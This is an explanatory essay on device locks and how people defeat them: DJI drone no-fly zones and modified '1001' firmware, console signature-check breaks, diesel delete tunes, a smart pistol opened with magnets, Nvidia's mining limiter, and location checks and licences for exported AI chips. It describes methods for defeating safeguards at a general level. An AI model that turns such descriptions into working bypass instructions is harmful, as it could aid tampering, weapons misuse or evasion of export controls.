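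DJI did not dispute any of this. Its spokesman Adam Lisberg told VICE that people who defeated the zones were defeating a system "that was not designed to be undefeatable". Bruce Schneier (2015) had predicted in *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones* that the zones would fail in all the same ways as digital rights management, the copy protection on films and music. The comparison fits the attacks better than the people involved, because many people want to copy a film but hardly any hobbyists set out to fly through an airport's approach path.

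### From the White House to Mosul

DJI set its first no-fly zones around airports, when regulators had few rules for consumer drones. On 26 January 2015 a government employee, who had reportedly been drinking, crashed a DJI Phantom on the White House grounds. Within two days DJI announced a no-fly zone extending 15.5 miles from the centre of Washington and said its map would soon cover more than 10,000 airports. The pilot seems to have been careless rather than hostile, and a drone that would not start there would probably have prevented the incident.

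That summer, the Department of Homeland Security issued an alert after drones flew close to airliners at New York's Kennedy airport three days in a row. Senator Charles Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in America, but it stalled.

On 17 November 2015 DJI announced GEO, a new version of its geofence that added temporary zones around fires and stadium events and let verified users unlock some areas themselves. A rival, 3D Robotics, launched its own geofence the same week. Kevin Pomfret, a lawyer, told Leswing that such systems might help the industry "hold off on draconian legislation".

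DJI added no-fly zones over large parts of Syria and Iraq between 25 and 27 February 2017, according to IBTimes UK. Kevin Finisterre, an analyst at the security company Department 13, found the new zones. Iraqi forces were attacking the Islamic State in Mosul at the time, and Islamic State fighters had been using consumer drones as weapons. DJI spokesman Adam Lisberg would not say whether a government had asked for the zones.

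These zones were poorly suited to their apparent purpose. A fighter could avoid them by not updating the drone's software, while a journalist who kept it up to date had to apply to DJI and wait, sometimes for several days. There is no public evidence that the zones stopped an attack. Lisberg said DJI had not wanted "an arms race" with people who misused its drones.

The episode also showed how easily a manufacturer can use a safety system for other purposes. DJI already had a no-fly zone around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. VICE warned that DJI could also keep drones away from a protest or a factory farm if a government or a company asked. Jason Schultz, a law professor, told VICE that car owners aren't allowed to drive onto a military base either, but that the geofence gave the manufacturer, not the owner, control over whether to break the rule.

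### Modified drones in Ukraine

In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov asked DJI to deactivate drones that Russian forces were using. He wanted it to block those bought and activated in Russia, Syria or Lebanon, according to the South China Morning Post. DJI replied that it could not deactivate individual drones but could set a no-fly zone over all of Ukraine. The zone would affect every DJI drone there, "no matter who is flying them", DJI wrote in its letter (DroneDJ, 2022). It added that geofencing was "not foolproof" and that the zone would not reach drones whose users stayed offline.

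The offer was unattractive to Ukraine, whose own forces relied on the same drones. Both armies were operating in the same area, so a no-fly zone would have restricted both. It would also have done the most harm to whichever side updated its drones more diligently.

DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported, but drones kept arriving through third parties. The analyst Greenwood examined more than 1,000 cases of drone use over the next year and could identify the type of drone in about half. According to Michigan Public (2023), more than half of those cases involved DJI models.

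Ukrainian units first wanted to remove the location broadcast from their DJI drones' firmware, not the no-fly zones. The drones broadcast their own positions and those of their pilots, and DJI sold a receiver called AeroScope that picked up the signal. Ukrainian officials believed that Russian forces used AeroScope to find pilots and shell them. DJI said that it could not turn the broadcast off. That was false, according to C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022), and drone researchers had quietly shown this in 2018.

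In May 2022 programmers released free software that turned the broadcast off. By about June, according to a drone researcher and a Ukrainian officer, DJI was shipping drones with firmware that prevented this. The contest resembled the arms race that Lisberg had hoped to avoid, though it was over identification rather than no-fly zones. DJI's false statement also shows the risk of relying on a maker's description of its own limits.

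Some units bought another manufacturer's drones instead. A March 2022 video showed Ukrainian forces testing a bomb-dropping mechanism on an Autel drone. DroneXL's *Ukrainian forces convert Autel drone into Baby Bayraktar to surprise Russian troops* (2022) noted that Autel drones had no geofence and that AeroScope could not detect them.

The best-documented modified firmware is "1001", made for the DJI Mavic 3 by a Russian volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front, which released the first version in summer 2023. According to Shakirov in *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, it removed the no-fly zones, lifted the limits on height and distance, and turned off the identification broadcast. It also let pilots fly without GPS, so that false GPS signals could not mislead the drone. Once it was installed, nobody could restore the original firmware.

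The group did not publish the firmware. It supplied special laptops to service centres, more than 400 of them by August 2024, and the centres installed the firmware on the drones. Shakirov thinks the group wanted to keep the firmware from civilians and Ukrainian forces, although there have been occasional reports of leaks.

| Date | Drones modified so far, by the group's own count |
|---|---|
| Early August 2024 | More than 90,000 |
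| 16 August 2024 | 100,000 |
| 2 March 2025 | 200,000 |
| End of May 2025 | 250,000 |

Nobody can verify these figures, and the military analyst Samuel Bendett doubted the first of them, according to DroneXL (2024). Shakirov finds them plausible because about 500 drones a day comes to only one or two per service centre. Even if the true number is a fifth of the claim, the development cost per drone is small. If the firmware had cost a hypothetical $1 million to develop, that would be $4 per drone for 250,000 drones and $20 for 50,000.

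The volunteers had become key-holders by controlling the laptops and servers, which gave attackers a target. In July 2025 unidentified hackers broke into the servers, displayed false messages on the laptops and shut the system down. The volunteers said the firmware was intact but told the centres to disconnect their laptops. Shakirov estimated that each day of the pause would leave 500 to 560 drones unmodified, though other modified firmware was available.

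Ukrainian forces also reprogram DJI drones to get round the restrictions, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. Bypassing the geofence took either army only a little workshop effort.

### What logged flights show

Hobbyists are a fairer test of the geofence, because DJI designed it for them. The most useful evidence comes from Tampa, Florida, where Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues put an AeroScope on a roof for 19 days in February and March 2018. After discarding records without a location and some from a road show, they had 258 records from 77 drones and compared the positions with DJI's map.

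None of the records was inside a Restricted Zone, and only two were inside an Authorization Zone. Half of them, 129, were inside an Enhanced Warning Zone, where the pilot could fly after dismissing a message. Wallace and colleagues concluded that a geofence works only if it restricts the flight as well as warning the pilot.

That conclusion is plausible, but the study can't prove it. A sensor records only flights, so it misses pilots who gave up because a geofence stopped them from taking off or because they read a warning. The locations of the zones also affect the comparison. Few people would launch a drone inside an airport's inner circle even without a geofence, whereas 38 per cent of the records came from near single-family houses, and many pilots were probably flying at home. If Enhanced Warning Zones covered about half of the area where people normally fly, about half of the flights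 would take place inside them even if every pilot ignored the map.

The sample is also small. If the 77 drones count as independent cases, finding none in a Restricted Zone is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 4 per cent. AeroScope detected only DJI drones with a working broadcast, so it would have missed pilots who had modified the firmware or bought another brand.

The Restricted Zones left out some dangerous places. One cluster of drone flights was 1.4 miles from a runway at Peter O. Knight, a small Tampa airport, where a landing aircraft would be at about 387 feet. Seventeen of the recorded altitudes there were between 300 and 400 feet. Three downtown helipads had only Warning Zones, which were not always centred on the pads.

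A second study counted 192 flights by 73 DJI drones near Daytona Beach airport over 13 days in May 2018, according to AVweb. Its researchers, from the same university as most of the Tampa team, also found the zones relatively ineffective unless they restricted flight, Dronebelow reported.

The largest of these studies, *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (Wallace, Rice and colleagues, 2025), ran from November 2023 to November 2024, the last full year of the American geofence. Wallace and Rice's team placed sensors near airports in Indiana and Florida for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. They tried to match each flight in controlled airspace with a permission from LAANC, the automated approval system.

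| Airport | Flights in controlled airspace | Flights with no matching approval |
|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 333 |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 156 |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 255 |

Two-thirds of the flights had no match. Some of these pilots may have had another kind of permission, which the researchers could not check. But DJI drones dominated the traffic, and the company's geofence did not keep drones out of controlled airspace as a whole. The zones where the geofence blocked flight covered much less ground than the zones where the law required permission. The sensors also recorded one drone that took off from a fast-food restaurant and flew over a federal prison and a county jail.

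Sightings by aircraft crews give only a poor national picture. The FAA received 1,762 reports in 2016, or 147 a month, and 1,699 in the first nine months of 2017, or about 188 a month. The rate rose by more than a quarter while GEO was in force, but the number of drones was also growing fast, and crews can rarely tell a drone's brand or whether its pilot had permission. Crews also miss most drones. At Daytona Beach, the sensors recorded 335 flights between February and August 2024, while the FAA's database lists five sightings there for the first nine months of that year.

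The studies suggest that blocking takeoff kept careless pilots out of the places where DJI applied the block, and that warnings did much less. They show almost nothing about determined pilots. The trade in modified firmware is better evidence about that group, and it suggests that the block does not stop them.

### The withdrawal

DJI began removing its no-fly zones in January 2024, in Britain and several European Union countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025, according to DJI (2025). The change took effect in the United States on 13 January 2025 and began in the rest of the world on 17 November 2025. Agricultural drones were to follow from December, and DJI planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026.

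Owners had to connect to the internet and accept an update to get the new map, as they had for the old one. A drone whose owner never updates it presumably still won't fly near some airports.

DJI lifted its American no-fly zones on 13 January, four days after one of its small drones hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles and damaged its wing. The no-fly zones were still in force at the time of the collision, but DJI had covered the fires only with a zone that pilots could unlock themselves. Welsh said firefighters needed to fly their own drones there. A hard block might have stopped them without stopping sightseers, who were less likely to have downloaded the new restriction.

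The pilot received 14 days in federal prison and 30 days of home detention and had to pay $156,000, according to DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025).

### DJI's reasons and the replies

DJI's main argument was that regulators hold the pilot responsible. No regulator had made geofencing compulsory in more than ten years, and the FAA confirmed to Hunterbrook Media that it did not require it. Hollister asked Welsh whether regulators might have seen no need for a rule because the largest maker already had a geofence. Welsh answered that this would be a bad reason, since drones from other makers could fly anywhere. His point is a fair objection to relying on DJI, but it does not show that removing the zones was safe.

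DJI's second argument was that Remote ID gave the authorities the tools to enforce the existing rules. Remote ID is an FAA rule that requires drones to broadcast the equivalent of a licence plate, and it came into full effect in early 2024.

But Remote ID helps identify a pilot and does not stop a flight. Drones under 250 grams are exempt, including the one that hit the firefighting aircraft. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) pointed out that the old zones had covered these light drones too. Remote ID also requires someone to receive its signal. Wallace, Rice and colleagues found that the sensors had a short range, that most air traffic controllers lacked them, and that many flights ended too quickly for anyone to intervene.

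DJI had a stronger argument about delay. A pilot could get approval from LAANC almost instantly but then have to wait for a DJI employee. Welsh said the company tried to respond within an hour, but that police and fire crews still lost time when they were sent to an unfamiliar area. When asked, DJI could not give an example of the delay leading to death or injury. Its airport zones also followed an international standard that did not always match the FAA's map, so DJI sometimes blocked pilots from flying where the law allowed it.

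The unlocking service was also expensive. Welsh said the burden on staff had been "growing exponentially", but denied that saving money was the focus. Some critics suspected that DJI was retaliating against a possible US ban on its new products. DJI denied retaliating, and the earlier change in Europe supports its denial.

DJI could have accepted all these arguments and still kept zones around the most sensitive sites. It considered doing so, but unlocked everything because it decided that even these zones would take responsibility away from the pilot. A few permanent zones around places like the White House would have caused little delay for roof surveyors, so DJI made this choice more on principle than out of practical need.

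Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, was one of the sharpest critics of the decision to drop geofencing in the US. He wrote that there was substantial evidence that geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety", and worried most about pilots who knew little about airspace. Hillary Grigonis, a licensed pilot, gave an example in Digital Camera World's *DJI says dropping a drone safety feature in the US*. She learned of a neighbour's private airstrip only when the DJI app showed a caution zone over her garden. The new system still gives such warnings but no longer stops pilots who ignore them, as many did in Tampa.

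DJI said it had seen "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe after the change, but published no figures. Wallace, Rice and colleagues predicted more flights into protected airspace in the United States, but they finished collecting data before DJI removed the American zones and said the effect was unknown.

Germany lost its zones in January 2024, but Finland kept them until June. A better test would compare how flights near airports changed in the two countries during those months. Researchers would need sensor records from both, because sightings miss too many drones.

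## Firmware locks on engines, guns, graphics cards and AI chips

Soldiers removed the no-fly zones from DJI's drones by replacing the firmware, the built-in software that controls a device's hardware. A maker can try to prevent this by building a device that runs only signed firmware, which carries the maker's cryptographic signature. Phones and game consoles use this technique. The US Congress is close to requiring security mechanisms on exported AI chips, and those mechanisms could use it too.

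### How a device checks a signature

The maker generates a private key and a public key, which are large numbers linked by a formula. It keeps the private key secret and stores the public key in every chip, in memory that nobody can rewrite. To sign a new version of the firmware, the maker runs the file through a hash function, which reduces it to a short number, and combines that number with the private key to produce the signature.

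When the device powers on, it first runs the boot ROM, a small program fixed in the silicon. The boot ROM hashes the stored firmware, uses the public key to check the hash against the signature, and stops if they don't match.

The arithmetic is short in RSA, a common signature method. The public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third, d. The maker turns a hash h into a signature s by calculating

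s = hᵈ mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The device then checks that

sᵉ mod n = h.

With n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a firmware hash of 4 gives a signature of 16, because 4⁷ = 16,384 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. The device calculates 16³ = 4,096, gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash, and starts. If someone alters the firmware so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the device stops. A forger could easily factor 33 into 3 × 11 and use the factors to work out d, but n in a real device typically has more than 600 digits.

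The boot ROM usually checks only the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the games or apps. A signature stays valid even after the maker finds a flaw in the code it covers, so careful makers build a counter into the chip so that it rejects older versions.

### Where the check fails

Nobody is likely to guess a signature, so attackers look for mistakes in how the maker signs or for a way around the check.

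Sony made such a mistake with the PlayStation 3. Its signatures consisted of two numbers, r and s, with

s = (z + r × d)/k,

where z is the hash, d is the private key and k is a secret number that the signer must choose afresh each time. (The division is a special kind that works on remainders, but the algebra is the same.) Sony used the same k for every signature, which also made r the same. In December 2010 a group of hackers called fail0verflow showed that two signatures were then enough to find the key. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

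k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂),

and then d = (s₁ × k − z₁)/r. Anyone with d could sign a program, and consoles already in people's homes would accept it as Sony's.

The start-up code can also have a flaw, like the one researchers published in 2018 in the boot ROM of the Nvidia chip inside Nintendo's Switch. In recovery mode, the chip copied data sent over USB without properly checking the data's length, so an attacker could overwrite the chip's working memory and take control before the chip checked any signature. Nintendo could fix the flaw in new consoles but not in those it had sold, because nobody can rewrite a boot ROM.

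An attacker can get past even a correctly written signature check by disturbing the hardware. Briefly dropping a processor's voltage at the right moment may make it skip an instruction. If that instruction is the one that stops the device after a bad signature, the device runs the firmware anyway. Hackers got past the Xbox 360's check in 2011 in a similar way, by sending short pulses on the wire that resets the processor.

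### Diesel pickups without their filters

Owners of American diesel pickups have removed a built-in limit on a larger scale than most hackers have. A modern diesel pickup sends some of its exhaust back through the engine to reduce nitrogen oxides, traps soot in a filter and cleans the remaining gas with catalysts. Software in the engine's control unit manages this equipment, and a diagnostic system turns on a warning light if any of it fails.

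Some owners want to avoid the cost of maintaining the emissions controls, and others want more power or better fuel economy. They buy a "delete tune", which reprograms the engine to run without the controls and keeps the warning light off. They can then replace the filter and catalysts with a hollow pipe.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimated from sellers' records that more than 550,000 heavier diesel pickups had lost their emissions controls in about a decade, or about 15 per cent of all such trucks originally certified with them. Over their lifetimes, the altered trucks would emit more than 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides, as much as adding over 9 million compliant pickups to the roads, or about sixteen for each altered truck.

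The investigators took sales figures from 26 companies and assumed that each delete tune or tuning device, used to defeat the manufacturer's software lock, went into one truck. They thought this was safe because sellers generally use a software lock of their own to tie each product to a single vehicle, often by requiring its identification number.

The EPA warned that its figure was not an estimate of tampering nationwide. The figure left out sellers the agency had not investigated and owners who changed the software but kept the filters. It may also have included some tunes that were never installed in a truck, but the omissions probably outweigh these, which would make the true number higher.

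American law forbids both the tampering and the sale of products that enable it, and the EPA mostly pursued sellers. By late 2020 it had resolved more than 70 civil cases involving over a million devices. In one EPA announcement, the largest penalty was $7.058 million against Freedom Performance, a web retailer, for 13,928 violations. That is about $507 per violation, roughly a tenth of the $4,819 maximum per device.

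The EPA made these devices a national enforcement priority for 2020 to 2023, and its website now describes that initiative in the past tense. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with onboard diagnostics. Sellers can still face civil penalties.

The owners had strong reasons to remove this limit, because they paid for the equipment and its upkeep while the cleaner air mostly benefited other people. They also had the truck at home and could take it to a garage willing to remove the limit. The software could not prevent this, so enforcement depended largely on the law.

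### A pistol and some magnets

The Armatix iP1, a .22 calibre pistol, was supposed to fire only when its owner's special watch was close by. The watch and pistol communicated by radio. Together they cost about $2,000.

In 2017 a hacker who goes by Plore fired the pistol without the watch by holding $15 worth of magnets against its side, according to Gizmodo's *$15 Magnet Hack Turns Smart Gun Into Regular Gun*. An electromagnet inside the pistol moved a metal part that blocked the firing pin, and Plore's magnets moved the same part from outside. Better cryptography between the watch and the pistol would not have helped, because the attack did not involve the communication between them.

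Plore found three ways to defeat the system with less than $50 of parts, according to AmmoLand's *Canada* (2017), a post from a Canadian shooting association. One used a pair of radios to relay the signal between the watch and the pistol, so the pistol would fire with the watch farther away than Armatix intended. Armatix's managing director did not dispute that Plore had hacked the gun. all4shooters (2017) reported that the company had announced no recall by early August.

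Plore also built a $20 transmitter that jammed the radio link and stopped the pistol from firing even for its owner. The link used a frequency near those of baby monitors and cordless phones. A police officer or a frightened householder would probably worry about this more than about the magnets, because the gun might not fire when they needed it. General Lemnitzer had a similar worry about locked nuclear weapons in 1962.

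The lock can still stop a small child who finds the pistol in a drawer from firing it, because the child is unlikely to have a stack of strong magnets and know where to hold them. A thief can look up the method, though, and someone in the United States who wants an unlocked pistol can usually buy one for well under $2,000.

### Half-speed mining

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because people were using them to earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum. This process, called mining, involves making an enormous number of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, which graphics cards do well. Nvidia, which designs the cards, gave its new GeForce RTX 3060 a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and halved its speed, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* explains. The limiter did not slow down games.

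Nvidia was confident that users could not remove the limiter. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* reported that the company described a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS". The driver is the program through which a computer controls the card, and the BIOS is the card's firmware. A driver altered to remove the limiter should therefore have failed the handshake.

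Within weeks Nvidia published a driver that lifted the limit. The company told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). Because the driver came from Nvidia, it could pass the handshake without anyone breaking it.

Hardware reviewer Andreas Schilling measured how much difference the driver made. HEXUS gives the speeds in megahashes, or millions of guesses, per second.

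| Software on the card | Mining speed (megahashes per second) |
|---|---|
| Standard driver, standard BIOS | 21.7 |
| Development driver, special BIOS | 35 |
| Development driver, standard BIOS | 41 |

The limiter had therefore worked as Nvidia promised, cutting the card to 53 per cent of its full speed. Users found that the leaked driver unlocked only one card per computer, which suited people who mined at home in spare hours but not those running warehouses full of cards. Nvidia took the driver off its website, but Notebookcheck found that people could still download it elsewhere.

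In May 2021 Nvidia began shipping revised cards that needed a newer driver, so their buyers could not use the leaked one. By August NBMiner, a mining program, could run limited cards at about 70 per cent of normal speed. In May 2022, about fifteen months after Nvidia introduced the limit, NiceHash, a company that runs a market for mining power, released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards.

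Developers of mining programs commonly take a small percentage of what their users earn, so they had a direct way to recover the cost of the research.

In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ stole files from Nvidia and demanded that the company remove the limiter. The group published two of the certificates Nvidia had used to sign software, and other criminals then used them to make malware look like Nvidia software.

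That September, Ethereum switched to a system that does not need mining, so the limiter no longer mattered to most buyers. Nvidia reportedly removed it from its drivers the following month.

### A console that held for twelve years

Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and its boot ROM was not hacked until March 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* attributes this to layered defences, a hardened start-up process and strong cryptography. Attackers had broken into or modified other consoles from the same period years earlier.

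Microsoft designed the Xbox One on the assumption that its owner might attack it. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) describes a 2019 talk in which Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer, explained the approach. The designers trusted only the main chip and assumed the owner could tamper with everything connected to it, including the memory and the disk. They had also learned from the Xbox 360, and the trick with the reset wire did not work on the Xbox One.

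Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, eventually hacked the Xbox One by disturbing its chip's voltage twice in quick succession. According to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), the first disturbance made the processor skip the code that sets up its memory protection. The second came while the processor was copying data and made it jump to instructions Gaasedelen had supplied. He first had to build new tools to see what was happening inside the chip.

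Pure Xbox (2026) reported that Gaasedelen called the result a hack "that cannot be patched" because it attacks code fixed in the silicon. But the hack is hard to repeat. According to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, the attacker has to remove some capacitors from the circuit board and attach a small programmable device to control the voltage, and the method works only on the original 2013 model.

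The lock on the oldest Xbox One went unbroken for twelve years, longer than Microsoft needed. Microsoft had released its next generation of consoles in 2020, so by 2026 few people would use the old one to pirate new games.

The lock may be weaker than its record suggests, because fewer people wanted to break it than one might expect. From 2016 Microsoft gave hobbyists a legal way to run their own programs on an ordinary console, in a separate developer mode, for a small registration fee. Many of the console's games also came out for PCs, where they were easier to pirate.

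The lock had already been partly bypassed in 2024, when a researcher used a flaw in the system software to run unapproved programs on the console, although the boot ROM and the copy protection on games stayed intact. Still, the Xbox One is the best evidence here that a company can build a lock that lasts for years on a device it has sold to millions of strangers.

### Finding a chip by the delay of its reply

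The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers move them there through other countries. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China.

One proposed remedy is to check a chip's location after it is sold. A server can do this by measuring how long the chip takes to answer. A satellite receiver would work poorly because chips in data centres are indoors and someone could broadcast false signals to the receiver.

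The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key stored inside it and sends back the signature. The random number is new each time, so nobody can record an old answer and replay it. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip is at most

d = ct/2

away, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, and one after 1 millisecond puts it within 150.

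The actual distance is usually much shorter, because light in a glass fibre travels at only about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip takes time to calculate its answer. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is. A holder can add delay but cannot reduce the time that light needs, so the relay trick that worked on the Armatix pistol would make a chip look more distant.

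Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a server there gets an answer from one of them within 10 milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen or anywhere else in mainland China. The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need an answer in less than a millisecond to rule out a chip on the other side. Servers in several places can narrow down a chip's location, since it has to be within range of all of them.

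Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A delay of about 0.2 milliseconds is enough to throw off the distance estimate by that much. That accuracy is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably distinguish two data centres in the same city.

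The method depends on the private key staying inside the chip. A laboratory that extracted the key could load it into an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer promptly while the chip worked in Beijing. Voltgrid News reports a similar warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed to be. A holder can also disconnect the chip from the server. The chip keeps working, and the missing replies don't reveal where it went.

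The check also does not identify who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing time in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and every chip there will pass. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued separate rules on this kind of remote access in November 2026. The rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

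### Licences that expire

A location check shows where a chip is but does not stop it from running. Some researchers have proposed adding a true built-in limit, a licence that the chip needs to run at full speed.

The key-holder would sign a short message licensing one particular chip to work for, say, 90 days. The chip would check the signature against the public key stored inside it, much as a console checks its firmware, and would slow down or stop when the licence ran out. To get a new licence, the owner would have to show that the chip was still in an approved place, perhaps by passing a delay check or letting an inspector in. Chips smuggled at random points in a 90-day licence would run for another 45 days on average.

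The chip needs a way to detect when the 90 days are over. Whoever holds the chip controls its power supply and could stop an ordinary clock, so designers might have the chip count calculations instead of days. It would then have to keep the count when the power goes off and reject any licence it has already used. A holder who reset the counter could use the same licence forever.

Licences would also make a leaked signing key more dangerous, because a thief could license every chip that accepted it, much as the PlayStation 3's exposed key let outsiders sign software for the console. The rightful key-holder could shut down a customer's data centre by refusing to renew its licences. If a broken connection or a fault in the licensing service stopped renewals, honest customers could lose the use of their chips along with smugglers.

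### Congress and Nvidia in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require less than this. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but it does not have to be able to disable the chip.

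The Commerce Department doesn't have to choose an electronic method either. It could use periodic inspections of the buyer's premises, statements from companies, or location checks by signal delay. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The objection is sound, because an audit the company expects mainly tests whether it can produce the right chips that day.

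The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

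Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the company announced a program called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the program. It uses server data and signal delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

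Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, by Nvidia's count. The company has not said when the requirement will start, which models it will cover or what will happen to a customer who refuses. The program relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so it will be less useful for tracking the older chips already in circulation.

By 4 December the bill was close to passing. House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December. If the bill became law, the Commerce Department would still have to choose the mechanism.

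### A state with ten thousand chips

A government that has acquired thousands of these chips is much better placed to defeat a lock than a hobbyist with a console. Suppose it has 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each, and that finding a way around a licence lock costs $20 million and applying it costs $500 a chip. The total is $2,500 a chip, about 8 per cent of its value. A company with 50 smuggled chips would have to spend $400,500 on each. The government could also ruin a hundred chips while practising, at a cost of another $3 million, or $300 for each of the 10,000.

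Gaasedelen's method is too awkward for most Xbox owners to use, but that awkwardness would not deter such a government. If an attack took an hour of soldering per chip, six technicians could modify all 10,000 in about a year.

The Xbox One suggests that a good lock could outlast the useful life of the AI chips it protects, since they lose much of their value within a few years. But the Xbox's attackers were mostly individuals, many of whom had easier options, and researchers who broke its lock had good reason to announce it. A state laboratory that broke a chip's lock would keep quiet, so the US government might believe for years that the lock still worked.

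Nvidia's mining driver is a more worrying precedent, because a government wouldn't need a highly skilled laboratory to benefit from a similar mistake. It could save a copy of any official release that lifted the limit and keep its chips offline so that they couldn't receive a correction. A counter that rejects old versions would not help, because it advances only when the chip installs a newer version.

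American officials would also have fewer ways to respond than the EPA, which could demand sales records from companies that sold delete tunes and fine them. They could do neither to a laboratory in Beijing. China could also turn to chips without American locks, such as Huawei's, though these are less capable. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors, so a lock controlled by Washington would give the country another reason to switch.

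Location checks are more promising against the companies that smuggled chips pass through than against a military laboratory that never expected to buy from Nvidia legally. A cloud provider in Malaysia depends on Nvidia for its next order, and would risk losing it if a few hundred of its chips stopped reporting. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped customers get approval for chips.

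## Weapons and services that depend on the supplier

The holder of a device with a firmware lock can try to bypass the lock in a workshop. Some suppliers avoid this problem by removing a capability before delivery, or by selling a device that needs a network, data or spare parts that only they provide. The holder then has to build or buy whatever is missing to get the forbidden use. An AI chip with an expiring licence would combine a lock with this kind of dependence.

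### Launchers altered before delivery

In June 2022 the United States began supplying Ukraine with HIMARS, truck-mounted launchers whose guided rockets fly about 70 kilometres. A standard HIMARS can also fire ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres. President Biden had said he would not send rocket systems that could strike into Russia, and President Volodymyr Zelensky promised not to use the launchers that way, according to The Hill's *US secretly modified HIMARS for Ukraine*.

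That December, American officials told the Wall Street Journal that the Pentagon had secretly altered the launchers so that they could not fire ATACMS. The administration feared that Ukraine might break its promise. The officials said the changes involved both hardware and software, according to LB.ua's *US modifies HIMARS provided to Ukraine*. The changes would also block long-range missiles that Ukraine built itself or got from another supplier. Eight other countries, including Poland and Romania, had ATACMS.

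In Task & Purpose's *US reportedly made sure HIMARS given to Ukraine couldn't fire long-range missiles*, an anonymous Ukrainian military official doubted the story, citing technical reasons for thinking that nobody could make a HIMARS incapable of launching ATACMS. TWZ's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can't Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* noted that a physical block would be awkward to design because the missile's canister has the same outer dimensions as a canister of ordinary rockets. Software that lacked the functions for launching ATACMS would avoid that difficulty. The Pentagon would not comment, so the evidence for the alteration is the word of unnamed officials.

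Nobody is known to have tested the change either. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, told Task & Purpose that it made no difference because Ukraine had no ATACMS to fire. He speculated that the devices that load target coordinates into American rockets and shells had a different limit, a no-fire zone over Russia.

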